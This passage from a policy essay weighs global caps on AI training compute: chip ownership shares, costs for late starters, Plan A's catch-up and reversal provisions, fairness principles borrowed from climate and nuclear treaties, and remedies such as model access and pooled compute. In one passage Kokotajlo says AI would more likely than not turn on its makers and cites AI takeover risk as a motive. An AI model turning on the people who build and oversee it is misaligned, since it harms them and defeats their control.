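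A low cap that exempts existing models would preserve much of the gap between the leader and late starters at the time it took effect. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a six-month lag equals about seven points. Late starters might narrow that gap with post-training and better tools, but the leader could use them too.

Most countries have no developer anywhere near the frontier, and for them access to open-weight models matters more than training. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), academic research and industrial use of AI in China and many other countries already rely on open models. These models appeal to governments that want more control than a contract with an American provider would give. Under a cap that let people keep existing models, such a country would trail the leader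 by the gap between the best closed and best open models. That gap is much smaller than a thousandfold difference in training compute suggests.

Falling costs help latecomers, though less reliably than they used to. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $5.6 million and one of 10^27 costs about $560 million. If computing power per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, a follower that reaches 10^27 in three years will pay about $165 million. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that an H100 costs more to rent than it did several years ago, because demand for chips has grown faster than efficiency has improved. If rents stay flat, the follower will still pay about $560 million.

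The cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls faster than the cost of a fixed amount of compute, because better methods also reduce the number of operations needed. If compute rental prices stay flat and better methods cut the operations needed to a third each year, matching today's $560 million run would cost about $21 million in three years. The later run would take about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would be allowed under a cap of 10^26 but not under a cap of 10^25.

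### Who has the chips

Estimates of national shares of computing power differ partly because some are based on where chips are and others on who owns them. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts by owner and finds that five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total.

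Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China currently has about 11% of global compute, measured by electrical power, and assumes its share will reach 15% by 2031, when Europe would have about 5%. Measuring by power overstates the share of a country whose chips are less efficient. Secrecy adds uncertainty, and estimates for China vary so much that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends that Washington require cloud companies to identify their customers.

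The table shows how much of its stock each group would need for a single 100-day training run. It assumes a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which is what Google's share implies, and uses Plan A's assumed pre-deal split of 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Needed for 10^27 FLOP | Needed for 10^28 | Needed for 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
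| United States | 16 million | 0.7% | 7% | 73% |
| China | 1.6 million | 7% | 73% | Seven times its stock |
| Everyone else | 2.4 million | 5% | 48% | Nearly five times its stock |

A higher cap favours whoever has the most chips. China could easily manage a run of 10^27, but a run of 10^28 would occupy nearly three-quarters of its chips for over three months. The rest of the world's chips belong to many companies in many countries, so nobody could easily gather half of them for one run. A cap of 10^29 would legally allow every country to do a run of that size, but only the United States could do one soon.

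American export controls limit how fast China can add to its stock of AI chips, but older chips remain useful for years. The Institute for Progress examined whether the United States should let Nvidia sell China the H200, a 2024 upgrade of the H100. It found that developers use each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years, and that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation. That month, President Trump said he would allow some H200 sales to China, and the rules have kept changing since.

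A state or firm that starts late can reach a fixed cap with older chips, given enough time and electricity, whereas catching up with a moving frontier requires the newest ones. Export controls would therefore do less to preserve a lead in model size after a cap is set than before. They would still affect how widely each country could use its models, since a country with ten times as many chips as another could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

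That difference could build up over time. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much. Such growth rates may never occur, but the example shows why a country might still feel shut out after it had caught up in training.

Some countries also lack reliable power. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reported an average of 87 blackouts a year in Sub-Saharan African countries and one in North America. A 100-day training run at 10^27 FLOP needs 116 megawatts without long interruptions, while one at 10^24 FLOP needs about 0.12 megawatts, which a diesel generator could supply.

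### Plan A's catch-up provisions

Plan A would deliberately help others catch up. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier, partly because it fears what a single company or government could do with the only superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo expects this to happen without a special programme if nobody lets AI rapidly improve itself and every company publishes its research.

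Compute would also become less concentrated. Forethought reports that in the scenario, the United States' share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. The American advantage over China shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. But total compute grows about 10,000-fold over the same period, so the United States would still have over 4,000 times as much as it started with.

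Forethought worries that if the deal then breaks down, China would have a much better chance of winning a race to superintelligence, because it would have far more compute than before and would know every published algorithm. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. It does not consider this objection decisive, because it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

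The plan would make the catch-up in compute reversible. If the deal broke down, Kokotajlo wants everyone to return roughly to where they were before it, with the data centres built since then destroyed. Countries would also keep some chips in "cold storage", in proportions that match the old 80/8/12 split. After the destruction, China would again have about a tenth as much compute as the United States.

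This deals with hardware but not knowledge, since Chinese researchers would still know the algorithms and Chinese chipmakers would probably still know how to make the best chips. It also gives China another reason not to retaliate if the United States cheats, because destroying the data centres would restore the tenfold American advantage. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

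Kokotajlo's broader reason for giving up some of the lead is that the lead itself is dangerous. He compares Plan A to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which leading powers accepted some restraint to get a deal, but notes that nuclear weapons hardly ever threaten their owners. He thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on its makers under current conditions, and he fears that an American president or company could use superintelligence to end democracy at home. If he is right, the United States would be giving up an advantage that it could not safely use. Someone who expects American developers to keep control of their models will see the same concession as a much greater loss.

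*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee, says that publishing everything would wipe out companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and a large part of the United States' lead over China. The essay predicts that governments will settle for a more limited system of outside auditors. That would preserve more of the American lead, but late starters would have to rediscover more for themselves.

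The two governments may also want incompatible things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports the view that China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that locked in American superiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He accepts that agreement would be difficult, but notes that other deals have looked impossible until circumstances changed.

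A single worldwide cap might be easier for China and the United States to sign because each government could describe it in its own way. China could say that the same limit applied to everyone, while the United States could point to its larger stock of chips and, if old models stayed in use, its better models. But because they would interpret the deal differently, each could also feel cheated later.

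Kokotajlo would now begin with American rules. He told Lawfare's podcast that he may regret writing a scenario in which little of importance happens before the deal with China, since serious domestic regulation would probably make China more likely to agree. Starting with American rules could work if China mostly follows American progress, but if it doesn't, the United States would give up part of its lead before getting anything in return.

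### The case from outside the lead

Governments of countries that trail in AI have said little about training caps, but they have often said that rules on AI must not keep them from developing it. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution sponsored by China on helping developing countries build AI capacity. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

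States that start late also object to having rules written for them. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. A treaty that the United States and China wrote between themselves would continue this exclusion. Under Plan A, other countries would eventually join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would host data centres and receive access to the models and a share of the wealth, though Astral Codex Ten adds that their participation isn't strictly necessary. Friedman objects that the plan treats host countries as convenient places to put data centres, when they are sovereign states with their own interests.

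The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how an unequal bargain can work and why it causes resentment. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every country joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, never joined and built its own bomb.

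Like the nuclear treaty, a cap of 10^24 that exempted existing models would favor those who built before a set date. It would be fairer than the treaty in one way, because the leaders could not train new large models either, whereas the treaty did not stop nuclear states from building more bombs. It would be harsher in another, because a country without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, whereas the models above the cap would be the best tools for ordinary work as well as the most dangerous ones. A hospital in Lagos that wanted to use such a model would have to buy it from an American or Chinese company, because no Nigerian company could lawfully build one.

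China would not necessarily side with the countries that feel shut out. It has existing models to protect, and it may care less than the United States about training models with the most compute. Chan describes its policymakers as aiming to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government rather than build artificial general intelligence. A government with that aim might readily accept a cap if it could keep those models and buy more chips to run them.

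### Equal limits, equal shares and past use

Debates over climate policy help to separate three ideas of fairness that arguments about AI tend to mix. The first is that the same limit should apply to everyone. The second is that everyone should have an equal share of whatever is scarce. In 1991 the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued on this basis that each person has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. The third, grandfathering, gives larger allowances to those who have used more in the past.

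A worldwide training cap applies the same limit to every country's training runs. It does not require dividing compute into shares, because one country's run does not reduce what another may train, whereas each tonne of carbon one country emits leaves less for the rest. Equal shares become relevant only if the treaty also limits the number of large runs or the total stock of chips. Dividing today's 20 million H100-equivalents by population would give India about 3.6 million and the United States about 0.8 million, a twentieth of the 16 million the table lists for the United States, and no American government would sign a treaty on those terms.

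Past use is the easiest of these principles to negotiate, though it is the hardest to defend. In 2011 the philosopher Luc Bovens used John Locke's theory of property to give a limited defence of it for emissions. Locke thought people could come to own part of what was held in common by working on it, provided they left enough and as good for others. Early industrial countries built their economies on using the atmosphere when nobody thought it was scarce. Critics answer that these countries did not leave enough for those who came later, and that having caused a problem is a strange reason to receive more.

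Whether AI leaders meet Locke's condition depends on the level of the cap. Under a cap at the frontier, a latecomer can still train a model as large as the leader's, so the leader has left enough for others. The condition is not met under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because latecomers could not match the models the leader has already trained. The argument is stronger for letting owners keep old models than for letting them train large new ones, because they have already done the work on the old models and may have had no reason to expect a ban. National caps set at each country's past level would let the leaders keep training large new models without a comparable justification.

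Safety is another argument for equal limits, since a higher cap would create the same risk in poorer countries as in rich ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. That worked because the damage depended on the world's total emissions, and poorer countries emitted little. By contrast, a single training run past the danger point could cause a catastrophe. Compensation for latecomers therefore has to be something other than permission to exceed the cap.

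### Remedies for latecomers

The cheapest way to help latecomers is to guarantee them access to the best models that remain in use. Suppose a treaty promised a billion people 10,000 tokens a day each, or about 7,500 words. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so about 86,000 H100s running at a tenth of peak speed could provide this. That is less than half a percent of the world's stock of chips. A much larger model that activates a trillion parameters would need about 2.3 million H100s, or more than a tenth of the stock.

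Access to someone else's model would give most people most of what they want from AI, but the supplier could withdraw it in a dispute, raise the price or read what users ask. Running copies of the model in several countries would make it harder to cut users off, but would give thieves more places to steal it from. A country could keep an open model as a backup, provided the treaty didn't forbid running it.

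Latecomers could pool compute to train their own models, which would matter more under a higher cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, hardly anyone would need to pool, because the 116 H100s for a 100-day run cost about $3.6 million. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the chips would cost $3.6 billion. Twenty governments could each contribute $180 million, put the site somewhere with reliable power, and take turns using it. Inspectors would also have one site to watch instead of twenty. The members would still have to agree on whose model to train first, and they could not buy the chips if the United States refused to export them.

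Some existing proposals for pooling aim to help only certain countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges democracies to build partnerships that would let them dominate the AI value chain together. That might help Canada or Japan catch up, but countries outside the partnerships would face a stronger group of leading countries.

Negotiators could also reserve quotas of training runs for countries that start late. If a treaty allowed 20 runs a year above 10^26 FLOP, for example, it could set aside eight for countries that had never done one. Countries without the chips might then sell their places to companies that had them. They would earn some money, but the leaders would end up doing all the runs. If the treaty forbade such sales, many places might go unused. Quotas make most sense combined with pooled compute, so that the countries holding the places can use them.

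The United States has already tried national quotas for a different purpose. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration dropped them that May. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* found that American policy at the time partly assumed the United States could use its dominance to make other countries dependent and set conditions on their access to compute. After that, governments may well suspect that a quota is a ceiling on what they can have. A treaty would need to promise them a minimum supply of chips and say what happens if an exporter fails to deliver it.

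### Whether leading firms want limits that protect them

Critics suspect that the leading companies calling for slower development want to protect their position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Amodei's plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise whenever they got in its way. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. He would rather have the government enforce rules than let the industry design them, and argues that outside supervision works in banking because the law requires banks to accept it.

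Amodei has not proposed a training cap, and he opposes a pause. But the charge would be a strong one against a company that supported a low cap with unrestricted use of existing models. The owners of the best models would be safe from new competitors, and could raise prices or spend less on improving the service. The same company would gain little from a cap set at the frontier, because rivals could match the size of its training runs within a few years.

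Even a leading company might oppose a cap that protected its lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic is telling investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion, and a company that could never again train a larger model would have trouble justifying that figure. A cap would protect its present revenue but take away much of the growth that investors are paying for. This may be why the big companies have asked for waiting periods and outside evaluators, which slow everyone a little but let the competition continue.

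A proposal can be right even if it benefits its author, and the governments that complain of exclusion also favour principles that suit them. India, for example, would gain a lot from equal shares per person. But self-interest is a good reason to examine the rule for old models closely, because a small change in its wording could be worth billions of dollars to a few firms. Negotiators could reduce that windfall by taxing the revenue from models above the cap and spending the money on latecomers' access.
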